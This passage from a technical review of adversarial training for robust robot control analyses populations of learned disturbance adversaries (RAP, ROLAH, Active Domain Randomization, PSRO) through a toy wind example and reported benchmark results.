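The controller now learns to cancel the average wind. If two of three winds sit at +1 and the third at −1, the average is 1/3 and the controller settles at u = −1/3. Its worst-case cost is (4/3)² = 1.78, which it pays when the wind blows at −1. This is much closer to the optimum of 1 than to the cost of 4 that follows from training against one wind. Averaging over the random starts gives:

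| Adversaries | Chance that all land on one side | Average worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.33 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 1.95 |
| 11 | 0.1% | 1.58 |

The first few adversaries bring most of the improvement. In a large population of n adversaries, the excess over 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many adversaries.

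The uneven split persists because the winds are updated by local search. At u = −1/3, the two winds at +1 each cause a cost of 0.44, and jumping to −1 would raise it to 1.78. But the slope at +1 still pushes them towards +1, so they stay there. The population helps here only because the local search misses the worst case. With a global search, all three winds would switch sides together, and training would cycle between costs of 0 and 4, as it does with a single adversary.

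If the controller stays at 0 while the winds learn, their diversity depends entirely on chance. A fast controller does better. Suppose it always cancels the average wind m, so that u = −m. The slope for wind i is then 2(wᵢ − m), so winds above the average rise and winds below it fall. Any population of two or more winds with different starting values therefore ends up covering both ends. With three adversaries, two always end up at one end and one at the other, and the worst-case cost is 1.78.

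This makes precise the argument that overfitting to one adversary leaves the controller vulnerable to another. It also explains when each order of max and min applies. When the controller learns quickly, the adversaries optimize the objective in which they commit first, where a population matters. They return to the objective in which they all become identical if they learn very quickly themselves. RAP should therefore work best when the adversaries learn slowly relative to the controller. This is consistent with Tessler and colleagues' finding that performance dropped when they gave the adversary more updates.

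Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why multiple adversaries help. They suggest that the population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or that it may raise the chance that one adversary is strong. They also ask whether the benefit would disappear if a single adversary had a source of randomness as an extra input. For the wind, one network could represent the whole mixture by taking a random number drawn before the episode and blowing at +1 if the number is positive and at −1 if it is negative. They do not test such an adversary.

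### Transfer to changed mass and friction

In their main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues tested how well controllers handle changes in the robot's body and surroundings when no adversary is present. They compared controllers trained with zero, one, three or five adversaries on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. They also trained a controller on each robot with domain randomization.

Return against an adversary is an unreliable basis for choosing training settings because it depends on the strength of both the controller and the adversary. A high return may only mean that the adversary is weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore picked the settings with the best average return on a validation grid of masses and frictions. The grid spans the same ranges that domain randomization trains on, which should give domain randomization a large advantage there. On Half-Cheetah and Ant, the grid scales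 friction by factors from 0.1 to 0.9 and mass by factors from 0.5 to 1.5.

After choosing the settings, the experimenters trained ten seeds of each controller and gave them eight held-out tests per robot. Each test sets some surfaces, such as the foot, the thigh or the floor, to the highest friction in the range and all the others to the lowest. The table gives the average return on the grid and on the held-out tests, along with the average return on whichever held-out test went worst:

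| Robot and measure | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Hopper, worst test | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| Half-Cheetah, grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
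| Half-Cheetah, worst test | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |
| Ant, worst test | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

Populations helped most clearly on Hopper. On the grid, training against a single adversary produced a slightly worse controller than ordinary training, while training against three nearly doubled the return. Pinto and colleagues had seen consistent gains from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because the earlier paper applied hand-picked forces to particular body parts.

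However, Hopper's gain comes from only five of the eight held-out tests. In those five, the controllers trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240, compared with 1,140 to 1,200 for one adversary and 410 to 430 for none. In the other three, every controller trained with adversaries scored between 490 and 610, about the same as the 550 to 560 from ordinary training. That is well below the roughly 1,000 for standing still, so these robots must have fallen early. Controllers trained with domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight tests.

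The returns within each group are so similar that the eight tests probably amount to two conditions. Hopper normally touches the ground only with its foot. When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the higher of their friction values, which for Hopper is the foot's. The paper's results list the last two tests out of order. If their labels are swapped, the three failures are exactly the tests with a high-friction foot. The adversaries would then have protected Hopper against a slippery foot but not a sticky one, which forces applied through the motors may be unable to reproduce.

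On Half-Cheetah, training against five adversaries gave 13% more return on the held-out tests than training against one, and training against three gave 7% more. The results also became less consistent, with standard deviations on individual tests between 260 and 730 for one adversary and between 790 and 1,250 for five. On the worst test, training against three adversaries did slightly worse than training against one.

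The Ant results provide almost no support for training against populations. The held-out returns were 3,206 with one adversary, 3,272 with three and 3,203 with five. On the four fairly easy tests, returns were 5,660 to 5,770 with populations, slightly higher than the 5,530 to 5,570 with a single adversary. On the four hard tests, returns averaged 773 with three adversaries and 725 with five, compared with 850 with one. If robustness means worst-case performance, the single adversary was the better choice on Ant.

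Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that training against a population beats training against a single adversary on all three robots, but they use the better of two population sizes for each robot. If the number of adversaries made no difference, at least one of the two sizes would still beat the single adversary by chance two times out of three. This selection hardly matters for Hopper, where both sizes won by a wide margin, but it is enough to explain the result on Ant.

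### Why domain randomization failed on Half-Cheetah

Domain randomization beat every adversarial method on Hopper and Ant but did far worse than ordinary training on Half-Cheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues report that the randomized controller did much better at low friction but worse elsewhere, which they attribute partly to the averaging in the objective.

This explanation can't be the main one. The validation grid measures average performance over the same range that the controller trained on. A controller that maximized that average would score at least 5,659, which ordinary training reaches with the same kind of network, but this one scored 3,864. So the optimization must have failed, which the paper also suggests as a partial cause. One held-out test is also hard to reconcile with the claim about low friction. In that test the floor and both feet are at their most slippery, yet the randomized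 controller scored 2,800 and ordinary training scored 4,400.

The choice of friction range mattered. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction factors from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on Half-Cheetah. The original range excludes the robot's normal friction, a factor of 1, and goes as low as a tenth of it.

Later work also finds that the width of the range affects transfer. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trained controllers with three learning algorithms and four widths of randomization. Narrow ranges often improved transfer to conditions near the normal ones, and wider ranges could reduce the gain. A range can also be too narrow. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following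 a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with a narrow range, 0.20 m/s with a middle one and 0.27 m/s with a wide one.

Adversarial training, which Vinitsky and colleagues argue avoids this tuning problem, removes the choice of friction range, but the designer still has to choose a limit on the adversary's strength. They kept that limit at 0.25 throughout, so we can't tell from their experiments how sensitive RAP is to it. They also used the mass and friction grid to choose RAP's training settings, which requires some of the same knowledge that domain randomization does.

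### Results from other groups

Dong and colleagues re-ran RAP with ten adversaries that push on body parts, as in RARL. They then froze each controller and trained new adversaries to minimize its return. The results below are normalized returns against these new adversaries, with standard deviations. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is an older relative of PPO.

| Robot and learning method | One adversary | RAP with ten |
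|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.68 ± 0.17 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.39 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.24 |

RAP was clearly better on Hopper with TRPO and worse on Hopper with PPO, and the other four differences were well within the spread. RAP also did worse on Walker2d with TRPO when there was no disturbance, with a return of 0.43 compared with 0.84 after training with one adversary. Dong and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which trains only against the worst few adversaries. Ten adversaries may also be too many for RAP.

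Populations did a little better in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained teams to win battles in the video game StarCraft II while an attacker changes some team members' actions. Averaged over six maps, RAP's teams won more often than teams trained against a single adversary:

| Attack during the test | One adversary | RAP | Random attacks in training |
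|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Random | 78.0% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Attackers from an evolutionary method | 77.9% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
| Coordinated "wolfpack" | 52.5% | 58.5% | 63.5% |

RAP outperformed training against a single adversary by 2 to 8 percentage points, with standard deviations of 3 to 9 points. Training against random attacks did better than RAP in three of the four tests, including the one with the strongest attack. Varied disturbances can evidently help even when nobody has optimized them to do harm.

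### How many adversaries are enough?

On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the number of adversaries up to eleven, the most that fit in their machines' memory. They trained ten seeds for each number. The average return on the held-out tests rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined.

Based on the wind example, this decline should not occur, because more winds improve the controller's worst case on average. But the experiment held the total number of training steps fixed, so each adversary learned from about 9,000 steps per round when there were eleven, compared with 33,000 when there were three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this left the adversaries undertrained and that the controller learned to exploit their weaknesses, but they did not test this explanation separately.

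*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) removed this problem by training every opponent for as many steps as the main agent. Training with a population of n opponents therefore takes n + 1 times as many steps as training the main agent alone. The experiments used two competitive games instead of robot disturbances. The baseline was self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself or a single opponent that learns alongside it.

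In Laser Tag, two players on a grid with obstacles try to hit each other with a light beam. Agents trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents were generally harder to beat when the population was larger. A new attacker needed nearly twice as much training to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents as to beat a self-play agent. Each increase in population size helped less than the previous one, and attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average.

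In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements. Training the aggressor against two defenders made it much more robust than self-play did, but training against four, eight or sixteen brought no clear further gain, even with equal training steps.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that the useful population size depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the number of dimensions in its state. Simple Push allows only a handful. They think adversaries limited to small disturbances may also have few distinct strategies, which would help explain why RAP stopped improving so early.

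Theory gives little guidance on how many adversaries to use. Dong and colleagues consider a set of fixed adversaries in which any two differ by more than ε in the return they allow some controller. If no further adversary can be added to the set under this rule, it always contains one within ε of the worst case. They say that about r/ε adversaries are needed, where r bounds the differences in return, but their theorem gives this number as a minimum size for the set and doesn't show that it is enough. For neural networks with thousands of weights, the set could be enormous.

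Because large populations take so much compute to train, Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would work as well if training made them as different from one another as possible.

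## Weighting and diversifying the adversaries

RAP gives every adversary the same share of the training and leaves the differences between them to chance. Both choices can go wrong in the wind example, where two winds at +1 outweigh a single wind at −1, and sometimes all the winds land on the same side. Some later methods therefore concentrate the training on the most harmful adversaries. Others make the adversaries differ more from one another, or draw many different disturbances from one network.

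### Training on the worst few

Dong and colleagues train the controller on the average of its k worst opponents. They call the method ROLAH, for "robust reinforcement learning with adversarial herds", and use ten adversaries with k = 3. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run episodes against all ten adversaries and estimate the controller's return against each.
2. Update the three adversaries with the lowest returns. The other seven keep their weights.
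3. Estimate all ten returns again, because the updates may have changed the ranking, and pick the worst three.
4. Run more episodes against these three and update the controller on all of them together.

With n adversaries, and I for the k that give the controller its lowest returns, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\;\frac1k\sum_{i\in I}J(\theta,\omega_i).$$

Suppose again that two winds sit at +1 and one at −1. Under equal weights the controller settles at u = −1/3, where its worst-case cost is 1.78. Suppose it instead trains only on the two worst winds, which at this point are the wind at −1 and one of the winds at +1. Their average cost is 1 + u², so the controller moves towards u = 0. If it overshoots, the two winds at +1 become the worst two, and training on them moves it back. It therefore settles at u = 0, the exact solution, where its worst-case cost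 is 1.

The improvement is large with ten winds, each equally likely to reach either end. Training on the worst three leads to u = 0 unless nine or more winds share an end, which happens about 2% of the time. The average worst-case cost is 1.02, compared with 1.59 under equal weights. However, weighting can't add a disturbance that no adversary plays, so if all ten winds are at +1, the controller learns u = −1 under either method.

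### Conditional value at risk

ROLAH's objective is the conditional value at risk over a population, an average over the worst 30% of its adversaries. At k = 1, the controller trains only on its single worst opponent, and at k = n the objective is the same as RAP's. One can also write the average as a choice of weights:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in I}J_i=\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iJ_i,\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac1k,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

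where J_i is the return against adversary i. An imaginary opponent distributes the training among the adversaries to do the most harm, but may give none of them more than 1/k of it. With k = 3, no adversary gets more than a third.

The measure was already familiar in robust control. Pinto and colleagues use it to motivate their single adversary, arguing that a stronger adversary makes the controller optimize lower percentiles of its return. Vinitsky and colleagues describe an earlier method, EPOpt, that trains only on the small share of simulator settings where the controller does worst. In 2020 they suggested similarly training only against the strongest adversaries in a population.

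Averaging over the worst adversaries is different from averaging over the worst episodes. Suppose one adversary always cuts the return from 1,000 to 700. A second leaves the return at 1,000 in 80% of episodes but makes the robot fall in the other 20%, which cuts it to 100. The second adversary leaves a higher average return, 820, so ROLAH ranks it as less harmful. But it is far more harmful in the worst 20% of episodes, where the average return is 100, compared with 700 under the first.

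A second reason to average over several adversaries, according to Dong and colleagues, is to keep the controller from being too pessimistic. In their helicopter example, the adversary may set physically impossible parameters, so the controller sacrifices performance in real conditions to survive impossible ones. As with RAP, averaging reduces this pessimism only if some of the adversaries are weaker than the worst case.

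### How many adversaries does the theory require?

Dong and colleagues use two theorems about fixed adversaries to support the use of a small group. They use the first to estimate that about r/ε sufficiently different adversaries come within ε of the worst case, where r bounds the differences in return. The theorem gives this number only as a minimum, but two of the colleagues, Hsu and Pajic, present it under the heading "Upper Bound" in slides from *Robust Control via Adversarial Training*.

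The theorem's minimum number of adversaries isn't valid either. Suppose the adversary has only two possible disturbances, and the largest difference between the returns they allow is 1. For ε = 0.01, the minimum is 100 adversaries, but only two exist.

The number of adversaries that suffices usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the disturbance. Suppose a disturbance consists of d numbers between −1 and 1, and the distance between two disturbances is the largest difference in any of these numbers. Covering every disturbance to within ε then takes about (1/ε)^d adversaries. At ε = 0.1, that is ten adversaries for d = 1 and a million for d = 6, the number of dimensions RARL's Half-Cheetah adversary controls at each step. A million adversaries would cover only pushes that stay constant for the whole episode.

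The second theorem draws the adversaries at random. If one draw has a chance p of landing close enough to the worst adversary, then n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that below δ, one needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If each draw has a 1% chance of a hit, it takes 299 draws to be 95% confident of at least one. With ten adversaries, as in the experiments, each draw would need a 26% chance of a hit to give the same confidence.

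The theorem assumes that the hit chance shrinks no faster than in proportion to ε. That is reasonable for a single number, but for uniform draws of d numbers the chance shrinks like ε^d. If each number has a 10% chance of landing close enough, the overall chance is 1% for two numbers and one in a million for six, so it would take about three million draws to be fairly sure of a hit. For a network with thousands of weights, random draws would practically never hit.

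The guarantee also assumes a single controller chosen independently of the draws. A controller trained against the drawn adversaries adapts to them, so its worst disturbance may not be close to any of them. ROLAH's adversaries learn by gradient steps, so neither theorem describes them, and experiments are needed to determine whether ten are enough.

### Results against fresh adversaries

Dong and colleagues tested ROLAH as they had tested RARL and RAP, by training new adversaries against each frozen controller, with ten random seeds. The normalized returns below are for controllers trained with TRPO:

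| Robot | No adversary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

ROLAH had the highest return on all three robots. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten seeds, its lead over RAP is between 2 and 3.5 standard errors on each. The evidence is weaker with PPO, where ROLAH only matched RARL on Hopper (0.87 against 0.88). It led RAP on Half-Cheetah (0.51 against 0.28) and Walker2d (0.71 against 0.53), but by only about 1.3 standard errors each.

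ROLAH may also have used more simulation than the other methods. It runs episodes against all ten adversaries twice per round just to rank them, so if every method trained for the same number of rounds (the paper lists 500), it used more simulated steps. Hsu and Pajic write in their slides that the benefit of a group of adversaries is "not obvious" when the actions are discrete.

Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over the whole population can reduce robustness. On Walker2d with TRPO, RAP's undisturbed return was only 0.43, compared with 0.85 for training without adversaries and 0.84 for ROLAH. Averaging is probably not the cause, because the gap nearly vanished with PPO, where RAP scored 0.90 and training without adversaries scored 0.94.

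In the most revealing experiment, Dong and colleagues tried a version of ROLAH on Hopper that updates all ten adversaries in every round instead of the worst three. The return against fresh adversaries fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the undisturbed return from 0.95 to 0.86. The controller even did badly against the worst adversary from its own training.

This version scored 0.63, no better than RAP's 0.70, although its controller still trained on the worst three adversaries. So ROLAH's advantage on Hopper seems to come more from leaving most of the adversaries unchanged than from the weights in the controller's objective.

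One likely reason is that the idle adversaries preserve old disturbances. Suppose three winds can each jump straight to the worst direction, all three are at +1, and the controller has learned u = −1. If all three learn, they jump to −1 together, and training cycles between costs of 0 and 4. If only the worst one learns, it jumps to −1 while the other two stay at +1. The controller moves up to counter the wind at −1, but once it passes 0, the winds at +1 are the worst again, so it settles near 0.

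### A distribution in place of a population

The same group later replaced the population with a probability distribution over adversaries. In *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025) search for the distribution that harms the controller most, and train the controller to maximize a low quantile of its return against that distribution. They want to correct two errors, which they observe do not cancel out. An incomplete search for the worst case makes the controller look safer than it is, and an adversary set that includes implausible disturbances makes training too pessimistic. A simplified version of the method takes less computation and, they report, performs almost as well.

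The distribution over adversaries needs some limit on its shape. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so an unrestricted worst-case distribution would put all its probability on the worst adversary, and the method would again consider only that one.

Unlike conditional value at risk, a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so it can miss a rare but severe disturbance. Suppose nine winds sit at +1 and one at −1. At u = −1, the nine winds cause no cost and the tenth causes a cost of 4. The 20% quantile of the return is the second-lowest of the ten returns, which is 0, so a controller that maximizes this quantile stays at u = −1. Conditional value at risk at the same level averages the two lowest returns, and a controller that maximizes it moves to u = 0.

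*Risk sensitivity* can also be combined with an ordinary learned adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), a method that does this, RACER, improved robustness to changed mass and friction noticeably faster than competing methods during the first 50 to 80 training rounds.

### Reweighting an ensemble of simulators

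Weights can apply to simulators as well as adversaries. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, keep an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters. Each has a prior weight ρ_i. Training shifts the weights towards the simulators in which the controller does worst, but limits how far they can move:

$$\min_{w}\sum_i w_iJ_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\ln\frac{w_i}{\rho_i}\le\kappa .$$

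The sum on the right is the relative entropy between the new weights and the prior, and κ is the budget for it. The solution has the exponential form of the entropy-regularized adversary:

$$w_i\propto\rho_i\,e^{-J_i/\tau}.$$

A larger budget lowers the temperature τ and puts more weight on the worst simulators. If ten simulators start with equal weights, moving all the weight to the worst one takes a budget of ln 10, or about 2.3. ROLAH's rule of equal weights on the worst three would take 1.2. With two winds at +1 and one at −1, a budget of 0.06 is enough to reach weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, which balance the two directions and bring the controller to u = 0.

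Kim and Sreenath use a similar rule within single time steps. Their program samples several possible next states from the ensemble and gives the less valuable ones more weight. A small network predicts how strongly to favor them in each situation. They reject the simpler rule of taking the worst sample, because putting all the weight on one of m equally likely samples uses a budget of ln m, which may exceed the limit. Episodes run in the normal simulator, and the ensemble affects only the critic's learning targets.

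Kim and Sreenath report that their controllers are more robust than those from earlier methods, including under dynamics outside the training range. They argue that testing a finite set of models leaves the dynamics between those models untested, and that their formulation avoids this. But reweighting only changes the probabilities of outcomes that some simulator in the ensemble already produces, so it can't add a floor more slippery than any the ensemble simulates.

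### Pushing adversaries apart

A year before RAP, *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) added an explicit diversity term to training. The members of its population, called particles, are small policies that propose simulator settings instead of pushing the robot. The designer chooses the ranges for these settings.

The particles learn by *Stein variational policy gradient*. Write R(ω_j) for the expected reward of particle j, and let k be a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical weights and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. Particle i then moves by

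$$\omega_i\leftarrow\omega_i+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\omega_j,\omega_i)\,\nabla R(\omega_j)+\tau\,\nabla_{\omega_j}k(\omega_j,\omega_i)\Big].$$

The first term moves each particle uphill, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The second pushes it away from particles with similar weights. If there is only one particle, the second term vanishes and the rule is ordinary gradient ascent. Many particles together approximate the same exponential distribution as Langevin dynamics at temperature τ, but they spread out by repelling one another instead of by adding noise.

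The repulsion may be too weak to move an adversary from one kind of disturbance to another. In one example, the winds are at 0.8 and 1, the controller is at u = 0 and the kernel is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the winds. The repulsion pushes the wind at 0.8 down while the cost gradients push it up, and the repulsion is stronger only if the temperature τ is above 9. The cost in this game never exceeds 4, so at that temperature the wind would be spread almost evenly over its range. If the adversaries are neural networks, two with very different weights can also behave identically, so distance between weights doesn't guarantee different disturbances.

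The particles in Active Domain Randomization are also rewarded differently from adversaries. The controller runs once with the simulator settings a particle proposes and once in a reference simulator, and a separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two runs apart. The particle's reward is higher when the discriminator can do this easily. This favours settings that change the controller's behaviour, which often but not always lower its return.

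Mehta and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varies between 8 and 20, with a normal value of 13. Weak engines make landing harder. A controller trained on strengths drawn uniformly from the whole range failed with the weakest engines, while one trained with Active Domain Randomization did nearly as well as one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11. The particles sampled fairly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the controller had learned to handle them, and finally moved to weak ones.

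In a second task, a robot arm pushes a puck whose friction and damping vary. The hard case, in which the puck slides freely, makes up only a quarter of the training settings. On settings outside the training range, the new method did better than uniform sampling in all but one region. Its results also varied less, as they did on a reaching arm with eight varying parameters. Mehta and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with the number of parameters, because uniform sampling then finds useful settings less often.

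The method in these comparisons both seeks out informative settings and keeps its particles apart. The baseline, uniform sampling, does neither, so the comparisons don't show that repulsion caused the gains. In the lunar lander, training on one narrow range was enough to do well on the whole range, so the search for difficult settings was probably more important than diversity.

Comparing how policies perform avoids the problem of comparing their weights. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) does this for cooperative games with the objective

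$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(U_i(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{\lambda}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}U_i(\pi_i,\pi_j)\Big).$$

Each of the m policies earns reward U for playing well with a copy of itself and a penalty, weighted by λ = 0.25 in the experiments, for playing well with the others. A policy could exploit this by learning to fail with any partner other than its copy, so the method requires every policy to be a best response to some partner. The formula doesn't carry over directly to robust control because the adversaries never play with one another, so a designer would have to compare them by the controllers they defeat.

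### Many adversaries in one network

An alternative is to train a single adversary and reward it for acting randomly. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams whose observations an attacker distorts. One part of the attacker decides how the team's actions should change, minimizing the team's expected reward while maximizing the entropy of its own choices. A second part distorts the observations to produce those changes. Zhou and colleagues prove that the first part converges to a global optimum in their entropy-regularized setting, and report that the teams withstood varied attacks in StarCraft II and simulated driving without losing performance in undisturbed runs.

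Entropy can also control how strong the adversary is during training. In one experiment on Ant, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lowered the attacker's temperature from 1,000 to 4 during training, so the attacks gradually became more harmful. This resembles the curriculum of Reddi and colleagues.

Entropy in each action doesn't by itself produce a steady wind, however, and networks that imitate an adversary's past actions have the same problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes *neural fictitious self-play*, which gives one adversary two outputs. The first learns a best response to the current controller, and the second learns to imitate the actions of all the best responses so far. The adversary plays a mixture of the two. The survey reports that this reduces cycling, and that researchers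 have combined the method with RARL for driving. But suppose half the past best responses blew steadily north and half steadily south. An imitator with a Gaussian output that sees only the current state would learn an average push of zero with a lot of noise, which is an easier opponent than either steady wind.

Models that generate whole trajectories avoid this. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the attacker learns a distribution over the future movements of other traffic, given the map and starting positions. Training makes movements that lower the controller's return more likely but keeps the distribution close to one learned from natural driving. Each sample covers a whole trajectory, so a disturbance can persist over time, and manoeuvres that real drivers hardly ever make stay rare. This constraint addresses the worry about implausible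 disturbances more directly than averaging over the worst few adversaries does.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. The method steers the model towards trajectories with low returns, and in effect optimizes the conditional value at risk of the return. ROLAH instead concentrates on adversaries that lead to a low average return.

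These methods show that one network can represent many disturbances, but they differ from RAP in too many ways to establish whether a single adversary with a random input would do as well as a population. Vinitsky and colleagues left that question open, and no published experiment seems to have compared the two directly.

The wind example suggests what to expect. Let the adversary flip a fair coin z = ±1 before the episode and blow at w = b + az, where a and b are its weights. Heads gives a wind of b + a and tails gives b − a. Gradient steps on a and b move these two winds exactly as if each belonged to a separate adversary:

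$$\frac{d(b+a)}{dt}=2(u+b+a),\qquad \frac{d(b-a)}{dt}=2(u+b-a).$$

In this game, one adversary that randomizes with a coin flip is the same as RAP with two adversaries. If the controller learns quickly, the two winds end up at opposite ends and the controller ends up at u = 0. If the controller stays at 0 while the winds learn, both winds end up on the same side half the time.

A larger network would behave differently because its outputs share most of their weights. Training on episodes with heads also changes its output on tails, which could make the two disturbances more similar. But it learns from every episode, while each of five separate adversaries learns from only a fifth of them. A fair experiment would keep the total number of episodes equal and check whether the trained adversary still responds to its random input.

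## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

In the populations described so far, any adversary can change during training, and a disturbance is lost once no adversary plays it. Training on the worst few adversaries seemed to help on Hopper mainly because the idle ones kept their old disturbances. Response-oracle methods preserve old disturbances deliberately, by freezing each policy when its training ends and storing it permanently. They then solve a small game among the stored policies to choose the mixture that the next policy trains against.

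### Planning a route past hidden sensors

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a mapped room without being seen. An opponent places hidden sensors before the robot sets off, and each placement adds a penalty for visiting some locations. The robot knows only which placements are possible. If it knew the actual placement, or the probability of each one, a standard shortest-path algorithm could find the route with the lowest expected penalty. A single linear program can solve the whole game, but it is slow on a detailed map.

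An *oracle* here is any algorithm that finds a best response. The *double oracle* method uses one for each player:

1. Store one strategy for each player.
2. Solve the *restricted game*, in which the players may mix only their stored strategies. The solution is a mixture p for the robot and q for the opponent.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching the full game.
4. Store the new responses and return to step 2. If neither response is new, stop.

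The best responses also show how far the method still has to go. Write c(x, y) for the cost when the robot plays x and the opponent plays y, and V for the value of the full game. Then

$$\underbrace{\min_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[c(x,y)]}_{\text{lower bound}}\;\le\;V\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_y\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[c(x,y)]}_{\text{upper bound}} .$$

The gap between the bounds is the exploitability of p and q, so one can stop as soon as it is small enough.

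McMahan and colleagues tested seven versions of the problem, and the method needed between 14 and 47 rounds. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 possible placements, it took 1.9 seconds, while the linear program took 57. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, it took 18 seconds, while the linear program took 8,713, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

This game is simpler than most robust control problems because the sensors never affect how the robot moves. The expected cost depends only on how often the robot visits each state and what it does there, so a single memoryless policy that randomizes in each state can match any mixture of routes. The expected cost is also the same whether the opponent draws one sensor placement for the whole episode or a new one at every step. If the opponent instead controlled a wind that pushes the robot, drawing once or at every step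 could change the expected cost greatly.

### From exact planning to learned policies

Lanctot and colleagues extended the method to games in which nobody can compute a best response exactly. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), reinforcement learning trains the responses and simulation estimates the payoffs. For a controller and an adversary, PSRO works as follows:

1. Store one controller and one adversary, usually untrained.
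2. Run many episodes for every pairing of a stored controller with a stored adversary, and enter the average returns in a *payoff table*.
3. Give the table to a solver, which returns a mixture for each player.
4. Train a new controller against the adversaries' mixture. Before each episode, the program draws one frozen adversary from it.
5. Train a new adversary against the controllers' mixture in the same way.
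6. Store both, fill in the missing table entries and return to step 3.

Training typically stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimated exploitability falls below a threshold (survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Space Response Oracles*).

The solver can be any rule that turns the table into a pair of mixtures. If it returns an equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is a learned version of double oracle. A solver that puts all weight on the newest opponent gives repeated best responses, which cycle forever in the wind example. A solver that weights all stored opponents equally gives *fictitious play*, an old method in which each player responds to the other's average past play.

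### The wind example, round by round

This example starts with u = −1 and w = +1, and uses exact best responses and an equilibrium solver. The controller already cancels this wind, so only the wind has a better response, w = −1. In round 2 the wind plays −1, and the controller responds with u = +1. Both players then have two strategies, which they mix evenly in round 3 for an expected cost of 2. The controller's best response to an even mixture of winds is u = 0.

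| Round | Stored u | Stored w | Value of restricted game | Bounds on the true value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 to 4 | w = −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1, −1 | 4 | 0 to 4 | u = +1 |
| 3 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | u = 0 |
| 4 | −1, 0, +1 | +1, −1 | 1 | depends on the solver | depends on the solver |

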